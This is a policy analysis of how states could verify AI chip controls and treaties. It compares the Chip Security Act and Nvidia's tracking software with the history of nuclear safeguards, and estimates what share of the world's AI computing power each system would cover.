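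Chinese scientists have gone further than officials in endorsing verification. In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings, called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by AI developers and potentially by other states. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. A later meeting in Shanghai called for red lines that others could verify. That meeting took place in July 2025, after the Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress and in the same month as the H20 summons, so prominent Chinese scientists were still endorsing verification in principle during the dispute over tracking, though none of them was negotiating for the government.

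Chinese institutions have kept other unofficial channels open. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, according to CISS (2026). The talks continued after the chip controls of 2022. The AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has posted a speech that calls for a global safety and verification regime, though posting a speech does not amount to adopting its proposals.

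The Tsinghua centre's website also carries a more suspicious article, which argues that uncertainty has turned the assessment of AI risk into "strategic gamesmanship" (CISS). According to the article, by stressing existential risks from frontier models, the United States presents its own technology companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Someone who believed this would see Nvidia's tracking software as another case of an American company offering to police a danger that American companies had helped to create.

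Researchers who favour a treaty find the overall picture hopeful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements. Its sources include the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which China, the United States and other governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was a diplomatic achievement, but it gave nobody the right to inspect anything. China, like the United States, has accepted the premise of a treaty more clearly than it has accepted any means of checking compliance.

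### The reply that Beijing would object anyway

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarises the argument of some people who distrust talks with China. They believe Beijing has a long record of insincerity in military talks and arms control, and would use negotiations about AI as a cover for complaining about export controls. If they are right, the United States would gain nothing by giving up chip tracking, because China would find another reason to refuse.

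Events offer some support for this. The only round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little, and China sent a delegation led by diplomats instead of technical experts. The talks took place before the Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress, so the bill cannot explain their failure. Beijing also objects to measures unrelated to tracking. In mid-2026 it criticised American guidance on the overseas units of Chinese companies, although lawyers cited in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said the guidance mostly clarified existing rules. China's foreign ministry protests so regularly that any one protest is weak evidence about the measure that prompted it.

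But the critics' evidence is mostly about what China says, and China can protest without giving anything up. The decision that matters is whether it would admit inspectors in return for inspecting American data centres, and no American measure has yet offered China that exchange. The evidence from Geneva is also dated. ChinaFile's contributor concedes that the critics may be right, but says China now pays more attention to frontier AI because it has advanced so quickly since the Biden administration. The Qiushi essay, which warns about human survival, also suggests that China is paying more attention.

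The reply is also hard to combine with the testbed claim. If China would refuse verification whatever the United States did, tracking exported chips would do no diplomatic harm, but better American verification technology would not bring a treaty with China any closer either. The mandates could then be justified only by the smuggling they stopped.

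## Nuclear safeguards that began as suppliers' conditions

International nuclear inspection began partly as a condition of sale. In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel to countries that agreed to let American officials check how the supplies were used. The International Atomic Energy Agency later took over many of these checks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, then extended inspection to nearly all nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons. This is the best precedent for the testbed claim, because national export conditions led to international verification. But most of the countries that accepted the early conditions were American allies or clients rather than rivals.

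### Atoms for Peace and American inspectors

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that countries with nuclear weapons should give some of their uranium and plutonium to a new agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that this would spread weapon material around the world. According to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), the best reply the Americans had was that "ways could be found" to prevent it. Fischer had helped negotiate the agency's founding statute and then worked there for 24 years.

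Without waiting for the agency, Congress changed US law in 1954 to allow nuclear exports, and Turkey signed the first agreement in May 1955. By the end of 1959, the United States had agreements with 42 countries. The agreements included supplier-imposed safeguards, the inspection and accounting duties that a nuclear exporter makes a condition of supply.

The Soviet Union competed for the same customers and had agreements with 26 countries by 1968. It required them to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel, which contains plutonium, but it did not inspect them. In 1956 American officials considered giving up nuclear exports because they doubted that inspection would work. They decided that withdrawing would leave the market to suppliers who worried less about weapons. Chip exporters now make a similar argument against strict controls.

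### The IAEA and India's objections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957. Member countries had to share its costs, but they had to accept inspection only if they received the agency's help or asked to be inspected. American negotiators based the inspection rules on their own country's export agreements. The rules gave IAEA inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" needed for their work. Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, adopted almost the same wording, so the export agreements had supplied the text for two international systems within a few years.

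India led the opposition. At the 1956 conference on the statute, its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause that would let the agency demand custody of surplus plutonium. Bhabha said this would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they helped. India also complained that inspecting natural uranium would favour countries with their own mines, and that inspections would never end if they covered each new generation of material made from the original supply. Several developing countries compared the system to colonialism.

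The conference softened the plutonium clause but kept most of the rest. In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet support, that the agency delay setting up an inspection division, and lost by 17 votes to 6. But India did not oppose extending the system to large reactors in 1963, when Canada and the United States were about to sell it power reactors. Fischer suggests that the sales may explain its silence. India's case gives limited support to the backlash claim, because India objected to inspection but still accepted it for reactors it wanted.

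Thailand, apparently prompted by the United States, added a clause allowing a country to ask the IAEA to inspect any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection. The clause later became a legal basis for inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In a separate article for the agency's bulletin, Fischer recalls that in 1957 the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", partly because nuclear material was plentiful and buyers could get it elsewhere. The agency adopted its first inspection rules in January 1961, for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, and carried out its first inspection the following year, in Norway.

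In June 1963 the Soviet Union began to support inspection. Relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow had come to regret helping China towards a nuclear weapon. Fischer thinks the main reason was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. The two superpowers were still rivals, but both now wanted third countries inspected.

### How Japan changed inspectors

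Japan's case shows how an exporter could hand its inspection rights to an international body. The original terms, set out in the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of Japan* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1958), let Japan buy or lease uranium containing up to 2,700 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In return, American officials could visit any place in Japan where they needed to account for the material, and make their own measurements.

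Under Article XI the two governments would consult on letting the IAEA, then less than a year old, run these checks, and if they could not agree, either could end the deal. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963) gives the terms on which the agency took over the checks in November 1963.

| | United States, from 1958 | IAEA, from November 1963 |
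|---|---|---|
| Design | Reviews the design of reactors and other relevant equipment | Reviews designs and major changes to them |
| Records | Can demand operating records and reports from Japan | Receives reports from Japan and the United States |
| Visits | American staff, with Japanese escorts if either side asks | IAEA inspectors |
| Inventory | Japan accounts to the United States for its material | The IAEA keeps a list and sends it to both governments every three months |
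| Violation | Can end the agreement and demand everything back | The IAEA's board reports it, can cut off aid and can ask the United States to demand everything back |

The handover covered two large reactors and 11 smaller ones or test assemblies. The United States suspended its own inspection rights only for items on the IAEA's list, so if the agency stopped inspecting something, American inspectors could return. This let the United States try IAEA inspections without permanently giving up its own.

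The agreement also placed a duty on the United States as the supplier. If Japan sent it plutonium from the listed reactors, it could not use that plutonium for weapons. The United States could keep the IAEA out of a particular plant if it let inspectors check an equal amount of material elsewhere in the country. The duty did not cover the rest of the American nuclear programme. The Chip Security Act has no counterpart to this duty or to Article XI.

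Japan had first proposed the transfer in 1958. It had several suppliers, including Britain, which signed its own agreement with Japan on the same day as the United States (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom*, 1959). One international inspectorate would probably be easier to deal with than one from each supplier. Japan also had a seat on the IAEA's board, and the agency could not share information about Japan with other governments without Japan's consent.

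The American reasons appear in the record of a congressional hearing, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that one set of rules would be more efficient and objective than many national ones, and could later help with disarmament. He added that American inspection could not prevent the spread of weapons while other countries also sold reactors.

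Fischer writes that every American partner except Japan at first objected strenuously to the IAEA taking over inspections. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, and the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. According to a summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic project, the Kennedy administration debated whether to persuade or coerce such countries and generally came to prefer persuasion. But Washington had a good deal of leverage, because many agreements were due for renewal and the partners still needed American supplies. By April 1965 the IAEA had taken over inspection of American supplies in 12 countries.

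### From single plants to whole countries

The safeguards system that the IAEA adopted in 1965, known by its document number INFCIRC/66, applied to particular plants and supplies. In 1966 the agency extended it to plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to fuel factories. By mid-1970 the agency had agreements with 32 countries that covered 78 research and power reactors.

A country could still have other plants that nobody inspected. Israel agreed in 1965 to IAEA inspection of a small American-supplied reactor at Nahal Soreq, but its more important reactor at Dimona had come from France and was not under IAEA inspection. A rule that applies only to exported American chips leaves a similar gap, because a buyer can use chips from another source in a separate building.

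The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in March 1970, closed this gap for the countries that joined without nuclear weapons. They promised not to acquire nuclear explosives and to accept full-scope safeguards, which means inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever had supplied it. In 1971 the IAEA set out the standard terms in another document, INFCIRC/153, after a committee in which 48 countries took part had worked on them for about nine months. Fischer says that inspecting single plants did much to prepare the agency for this larger task.

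The inspectors work rather like auditors. They divide nuclear sites into zones and draw up a balance for each. If B is the measured stock at the start of a period, R what the zone received or produced, S what left it, and E the measured stock at the end, then

material unaccounted for = (B + R − S) − E.

Suppose a zone starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should hold 90 kg. If inspectors measure 89.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, which may be due to theft or measurement error. The IAEA assumes 8 kg is enough for a country's first plutonium bomb.

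Each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them with independent measurements. On routine visits, inspectors go only to agreed "strategic points" in each plant, a limit that the industrial countries wanted in order to protect their businesses. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but until the 1990s it had never requested one at an undeclared site.

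### The exporters' groups of the 1970s

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied in return for a promise of peaceful use, without requiring inspections. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, an article on the American and Canadian response, finds that the explosion strengthened supporters of the NPT in both countries and led the two governments to take a harder line with their customers. Italy, Japan and South Korea, which had delayed ratifying the treaty, did so within about two years.

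Exporters had already begun to coordinate. In 1974, a committee named after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, published a list of nuclear equipment whose export would require IAEA inspection. A second group, including the Soviet Union, soon began to meet in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its rules also covered know-how. Under a sale from West Germany to Brazil, for example, Brazil would have to accept inspection of any other plant it built within 20 years that used essentially the same process.

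The exporters did not always agree on what to sell. The United States persuaded South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. France cancelled a similar sale to Pakistan, but only after Pakistan had received the plans. West Germany refused to abandon its sale to Brazil. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope inspection a general condition of supply only after the 1991 Gulf War, more than 35 years after the first American agreement. Export conditions had led to the treaty, and exporters had to keep using them to make it effective.

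The suppliers' conditions persisted afterwards. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out inspection work for the government, lists agreements with seven suppliers alongside the one with the IAEA.

### Euratom and the complaint of unequal treatment

Euratom wanted its own inspectors, and in 1958 the United States agreed to let them check American supplies. The American representative at the IAEA warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Washington went ahead because it wanted to strengthen Western Europe and tie West Germany to it, and because Euratom already had a working system while the IAEA did not. The decision kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. Fischer thinks the agency also lost Soviet support for several years as a result, since Moscow could no longer hope that the IAEA would watch West Germany.

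The NPT reopened the question. Euratom's members wanted their own organisation to carry out the treaty's inspections, with the IAEA only spot-checking its work, but the IAEA refused. Under a compromise signed in 1973, both would inspect, with Euratom spending more days at each plant. Japan insisted on nearly the same terms. The IAEA's negotiators gave technical reasons for these arrangements, but Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified the treaty without the arrangements.

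The arrangement was expensive because each organisation wanted its own inspector present for every task, and the IAEA inspected some plants in Euratom countries more often than similar plants elsewhere. In 1992 the two organisations agreed that where a task needed two people, each would send one. Between 1991 and 1995 the IAEA's inspection work in the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to 1,200, although the closure of some large plants accounted for about 700 of the 1,800 person-days saved.

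West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries also complained that the NPT did not require inspections in the five countries it allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Companies elsewhere would bear the cost of inspection and the risk to their trade secrets, while their American and British competitors would face neither.

The United States had already opened a few civilian reactors to the IAEA for practice, and two of the first three inspections at the Yankee power reactor were unannounced. In December 1967 the United States offered to accept inspection of all its nuclear plants except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer the same month. But the American agreement lets the government remove a plant from the list if it becomes important to national security, and move material to any other site. The offers addressed some of the commercial complaint but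 did not limit either country's nuclear weapons. Such a gap would be a serious defect in a treaty meant to limit AI training in both the United States and China.

The Soviet Union, which had long described foreign inspectors as a cover for spying, made its own offer in 1982. Its agreement took effect in 1985, 30 years after the first American export agreement, and China's followed in 1989.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

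Argentina and Brazil reached mutual inspection by another route. Both stayed outside the NPT and reserved the right to make "peaceful" nuclear explosives, and in the 1980s the Brazilian navy reportedly ran a uranium enrichment plant without outside inspection. After civilian governments replaced military ones, the two presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the countries founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

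Argentina, Brazil and ABACC then agreed with the IAEA on full-scope inspection. The IAEA says it cooperates closely with ABACC. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

The Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency, ABACC, is a better precedent for mutual verification than the American export agreements, because neither country depended on the other for supplies and both accepted the same duties. But the two countries had stopped treating each other as a military threat before they created it. ABACC is therefore evidence that mutual inspection can help former rivals keep a settlement, but weaker evidence that inspection could produce one.

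### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre twice a year and found no sign that declared material was missing. After the war, they confirmed that it was all still there. They also found that Iraq had been secretly designing a bomb and developing three methods of enriching uranium. By some estimates, the programme would have cost an industrial country more than $10 billion.

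Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, which had more than 80 buildings besides the ones under inspection. An earth bank hid much of the site, and the inspectors had no right to look behind it on routine visits.

The IAEA also set the frequency of visits by how much material each reactor held, not by the country's total. It assumed that a first bomb would need 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Iraq had more than that but had divided it between two reactors, so neither held enough to trigger more frequent visits. Documents that Iraq handed over in 1995 showed that it had planned to seize all of this fuel after a routine inspection and make one bomb before inspectors returned. A chip treaty that exempted small data centres would have the same weakness unless it added up each country's total.

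Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, concluded that inspectors needed three things to find secret sites: information on where to look, the right to go there at short notice, and support from the UN Security Council. North Korea soon showed how much they depended on the Security Council's support. In 1992, North Korea declared less than 100 grams of separated plutonium. Laboratory analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images showed two buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Blix demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA has no authority to punish violators (Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024, reviewing Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, *Inspectors for Peace*).

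In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. Countries that sign it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including factories that make parts for enrichment plants. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, and some places with no nuclear material, without calling the visit a special inspection, which would start a political confrontation. During the negotiations, several European governments objected that the protocol would be intrusive and that only responsible countries would sign it.

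The Additional Protocol came 42 years after the first American export agreement. Inspectors had learned a great deal about checking declared plants under the export agreements, but this had not prepared them to find undeclared ones. Chip export mandates would probably leave the same gap.

### How far the analogy holds for chips

The United States starts from a stronger position in AI chips than it had in nuclear technology. In the 1950s its customers could turn to Britain, Canada, France or the Soviet Union. Today's most advanced chips come mainly from Nvidia and a few other American designers.

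But the nuclear exporters had a form of leverage that chip exporters lack. Reactors need new fuel, and the 1958 agreement let Japan hold only enough American uranium to load its reactors and keep them running efficiently. Japan had to keep returning for more, and Washington could raise its conditions when it did. A chip can run for years without anything more from its maker, so the seller's leverage falls sharply on delivery unless the chip needs a renewable licence to operate.

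The American position could weaken further if customers can buy elsewhere. The nuclear exporters' rules became more effective once the Soviet Union joined, because buyers then had fewer suppliers who sold without conditions. For chips, the equivalent would be China attaching similar conditions to its own exports. Until it does, buyers may be able to avoid American tracking by choosing Chinese chips.

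Chips are much easier to count than nuclear material, which passes through some plants as liquid or powder. When the IAEA tested its methods at an American plant for separating plutonium in 1967, it could not account for a little under 0.3 percent of the material. At a plant separating 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 0.3 percent would be 24 kg, enough for three bombs. Chips can be counted one by one, so inspectors who expect 10,000 and find 9,970 know that exactly 30 are missing.

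Deciding how many missing chips matter is harder. The IAEA's figures for the amount of nuclear material needed for a first bomb come from a 1960s UN study, and the agency was still using them three decades later, although critics consider them too high. The equivalent number for chips falls every year as training becomes more efficient. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a factor of three a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips or accept that they would miss more.

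Obsolescence could also make untracked chips less dangerous over time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock that escapes inspection remains dangerous more or less forever. Chips wear out, and newer ones soon outperform them. If a treaty controlled all new production, the stock of untracked chips would shrink as old ones failed. Better training methods could make the remaining chips more useful in the meantime, so the danger would fall only if chips wore out faster than the methods improved.

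Nuclear material and AI chips both have civilian and military uses, but the forbidden use of nuclear material is easier to define and detect. The early agreements banned any "military purpose", and a French negotiator jokingly asked whether that would stop a nuclear power station from supplying electricity to a barracks. The NPT instead banned nuclear explosives and left countries free to use uranium in submarine engines. An AI treaty would need a similarly clear line, such as a limit on the computing in one training run. Violations would also be harder to detect, because a bomb-maker has to remove material from a reactor or fuel store, which leaves a gap in the accounts, but someone can train a forbidden model without moving any chips.

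The nuclear timetable would also be slow for AI. More than eight years passed between the first American export agreement and the handover in Japan, and almost 22 before the IAEA's treaty inspections could begin in West Germany and its Euratom partners. If the United States had a final rule on chip location by the end of 2027, the same intervals would end in 2036 and 2049. Governments could move faster because they can copy the nuclear example, but that would not settle political disputes over who inspects whom, which caused several of the nuclear delays.

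The largest difference is who has to accept inspection. Export conditions worked on countries that wanted American reactors and had no hope of inspecting the United States in return, but they never gave the United States access to Soviet weapons plants. The two superpowers monitored each other mainly by satellite until a missile treaty signed in 1987 allowed each to inspect the other's bases. They negotiated that treaty directly as rivals, and neither had bought its missiles from the other. Export conditions on chips could lead Malaysia or Singapore to accept international inspection much as Japan did, but China's negotiating position would be closer to the Soviet Union's.

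## Which states and which chips each system binds

A reciprocal treaty would have to cover chips in American data centres and chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. The Chip Security Act leaves out both groups, which is a large gap because about four fifths of the world's AI computing power is in the United States or China.

The 2025 versions of the bill also covered transfers abroad. That matters because American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made overseas, as CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner. A chip can go from Taiwan to Thailand without entering the United States.

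The exemption for American data centres is a problem even for export enforcement. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both companies have Chinese owners. The Act would not require either company to account for chips it keeps in California.

### Where the computing power is

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most useful public estimates of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory or the speed of connections between chips.

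Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including chips China made itself), and the remaining 18 percent elsewhere. The estimates rely mainly on customs records, which work well for this purpose because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

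The other set shows who owns the chips. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 9 percent, close to the estimate from customs records.

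Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. This matches the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report, so their figure probably counts H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 large data centres, some still under construction, represented 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27 percent of deployed computing power. This implies that the world total had grown to about 44 million.

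### How much each system would cover

Coverage is the share of the world's total chip computing power that belongs to chips that must report. Any reporting method the rule accepts counts equally, whether it is an annual inventory or a signed reply to a landmark server.

**The Chip Security Act.** Coverage would begin at zero because the Act would apply to chips exported or transferred after its rule took effect, perhaps in January 2028. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, chips installed before the rule will make up 1/2.5^t of the total after t years. Let s be the share of computing power outside the United States and China. The Act's coverage is then

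s(1 − 1/2.5^t).

With s at 18 percent, coverage reaches 11 percent after one year and 15 percent after two. The figures for early 2026 suggest a lower s. If the United States takes 78 percent of new computing power and China takes 10 percent, leaving 12 percent for other countries, coverage reaches 7 percent after one year and 10 percent after two.

These figures assume that every AI chip in third countries is an American design powerful enough to fall under the Act, that Commerce applies the rule everywhere it can, and that nobody resells older chips, since resale could bring those chips under the Act. The second assumption is generous because the June 2026 text lets Commerce do much less.

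The calculation also leaves out licensed sales to China. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the BIS rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them would be about 2 percent of a world total of 50 million. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each already obtained roughly 10,000 H200s, enough for a training run at the low end of Barnett's range. Even if the Act covered later shipments, the March version's test for illegal diversion to a country of concern would reveal little about chips licensed to be there.

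Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If these range from H100s to newer chips 2.5 times as fast, they make up 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the 44 million.

Coverage would rise if foreign neoclouds had to enrol, but public data do not show how many chips they own. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 3.36 million of the 20.2 million to owners other than China and the large companies that Epoch AI names. That group probably includes smuggled chips, and subtracting the median estimate of 660,000 leaves 2.7 million, or 13 percent of the total. If foreign neoclouds own half of these, all their chips are Nvidia's, and Nvidia makes them enrol existing chips, the requirement would cover about 7 percent of the total. The one-half share is a guess, and 13 percent is closer to an upper limit.

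Under a symmetric treaty, coverage would be 82 percent if only the United States and China joined and each declared every chip on its territory. If all states joined, coverage would nominally be 100 percent. If the chips estimated to have been smuggled went undeclared, it would fall to about 97 percent, or between 92 and 99 percent across Epoch AI's range.

| System | Main assumption | Coverage |
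|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence today | 100,000 GPUs, each equal to 1 to 2.5 H100s | 0.2–0.6% |
| Nvidia's neocloud requirement | Foreign neoclouds own half of the unassigned computing power | About 7% |
| Chip Security Act after two years | Commerce applies it fully in third countries | 10–15% |
| Treaty covering only the largest 60 or so sites | Every host country joins | About 27% |
| Treaty between the United States and China | Both declare every chip on their territory | 82% |
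| Treaty among all states | Only the estimated smuggled chips stay hidden | About 97% |

As the treaty row for large sites shows, a treaty could impose the same duties on both countries and still miss nearly three quarters of the computing power by exempting smaller buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

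A treaty that covers a high percentage of chips can still leave a dangerous number uncovered. The most complete treaty would leave out 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 66 training runs that use 10,000 each.

### If China makes more chips

More Chinese chip production would lower the Act's coverage in two ways. New chips made and used in China would increase the world total without adding any chips that must report. Chinese exports could also replace American chips in third countries, where the Act mostly applies.

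The table shows both effects. It sets today's world total of computing power at 100, keeps the American amount fixed at 72, and uses the Act's long-run coverage, once chips installed before the rule no longer matter.

| Change in Chinese production | World total | Chip Security Act | US–China treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 18% | 82% |
| Domestic chips double China's computing power | 110 | 16% | 84% |
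| Domestic chips quadruple it | 130 | 14% | 86% |
| They quadruple it and Chinese exports replace half the American chips in third countries | 130 | 7% | 86% |

Exports make the bigger difference to coverage. The checks could raise coverage if they led to more American exports, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects, or lower it if buyers resented them enough to choose Huawei.

For the next few years, though, China's share of production is more likely to fall. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

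China's reported plans would not necessarily reverse this. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart 2026) describes an industry ministry target of 9,800 exaFLOPS, or 9.8 × 10^21 operations per second. That is about 5 million H100-equivalents if the ministry counts 8-bit operations, or 10 million if it counts 16-bit operations. If the world's stock grew by only 50 percent a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would reach about 150 million by the end of 2030. The target would be 3 to 7 percent of that total, which is below China's current share.

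American demand is therefore the bigger threat to the Act's coverage. As more chips stay in the United States, third countries' share falls from 18 to 12 percent, which reduces long-run coverage more than a fourfold increase in Chinese computing power would.

A treaty would still need to cover Huawei's chips, however small their share. If the world adds 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia supplies half, Huawei output equal to 4% of Nvidia's would be 600,000 H100-equivalents, enough for many frontier training runs. Chinese owners would hold all of these chips from the start, outside any export rule.

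### Whether American chips would need new hardware

The US government could probably apply the same location checks to Nvidia chips in the United States without replacing the chips. The evidence for this is indirect, because Nvidia does not appear to have said publicly whether chips sold domestically carry the same keys and firmware as exported ones.

Several facts suggest that chips sold domestically have the same attestation hardware as exported ones. Nvidia describes attestation support by chip generation, not by country. The American cloud company Lambda was one of the first to try Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, so the software works on domestic customers' machines. A maker also can't always know where a chip will end up when it puts the identity key into the silicon. The servers in the Super Micro case, for example, allegedly started out at American assembly plants. Giving domestic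 chips a different kind of key would complicate production for no obvious benefit.

The clearest exceptions are models such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the limits on sales to China. Firmware could also differ between customers, but a maker can update it after sale. The timing method might work better in Virginia than in Malaysia, since the United States has a dense network and many places to put landmarks.

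Google's chips need separate work. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned almost 4 million H100-equivalents of its own TPU chips at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world's computing power. Their maker, Broadcom, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence do not show whether TPUs can answer a delay-based check. Google has built confidential computing for some of its hardware, so the security features may exist, but somebody would have to write and test the software. Inventories and site visits could cover TPUs in the meantime.

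The legal gap is harder to close, because an export law is poorly suited to imposing a permanent duty on domestic owners. Congress would probably have to create that duty separately. Representative Foster's proposal for licences to operate advanced GPUs could create it if the proposal covered American data centres.

Using the same equipment at home would answer the objection that the United States demands checks it will not accept itself. But it would not make the equipment acceptable to China, which would still want a say in the design and control of the keys.

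### Whether one-sided duties can teach a state to be inspected

The Chip Security Act gives the United States no practice in receiving foreign inspectors, because an American official always receives the report. If Chinese inspectors came to Virginia, the United States would face problems that the Act does not raise. It would have to decide which military sites to exempt, how to protect the models in the building and what to do if a company refused entry. It would also have to explain missing chips to a suspicious rival.

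The strongest evidence for this argument is the nuclear precedent. The United States already had years of experience inspecting other countries when it opened some civilian reactors to IAEA inspectors for practice, so American officials evidently saw something to gain from being inspected themselves.

Companies and third countries are already gaining experience with chip controls, and they will do much of the practical work under a treaty. The five American companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power include the largest cloud providers, which also run data centres abroad. If the Act makes Microsoft account for chips in Malaysia, it can use the same procedures in the United States. Foreign neoclouds will gain similar experience, and officials in Malaysia and Singapore may learn how to handle disputes between a data centre and a foreign inspector.

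*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* supports part of this reply. It notes that many verification methods work for domestic regulation as well as for treaties. It also argues that export controls can help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments a treaty must include. The location estimates support this, since two governments could together cover 82 percent of the world's computing power.

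But the reply is much stronger for companies than for governments. A Microsoft engineer can learn to reconcile serial numbers in any country, but experience in Malaysia gives the US government little practice at letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, which only it can decide to do. One-sided duties may therefore prepare the people who would carry out a treaty but not the governments that would have to agree to it.

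### What Washington would gain and lose

Equal duties would give Washington information it lacks. The estimated number of smuggled chips in China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese data centres are also hard to count. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese computing figures as lower bounds because the available data are opaque, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information. Trade records show why it helps to have accounts from both countries. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is a smuggling lead that neither country's records would have provided alone.

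In return, the United States would have to open its own, much larger industry to inspection. It has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so inspecting equal shares would expose about seven times as much American computing power as Chinese. Equal numbers of inspections would suit Washington better, since each would cover a larger part of China's total. Negotiators could call either arrangement reciprocal. Liang reports that China has only three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, so a rule limited to such sites would also expose the United States far more than China.

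Washington may prefer to avoid the trade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that strong export controls and very good security for AI models might preserve the American lead, at least for a while. The United States could then control frontier AI through domestic regulation, without a treaty. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Goujon and Reynolds say Washington could take a transactional approach to China on controls, enforce them robustly or, more probably, do something in between. Accepting inspectors on US soil would be a much larger concession than loosening chip sales.

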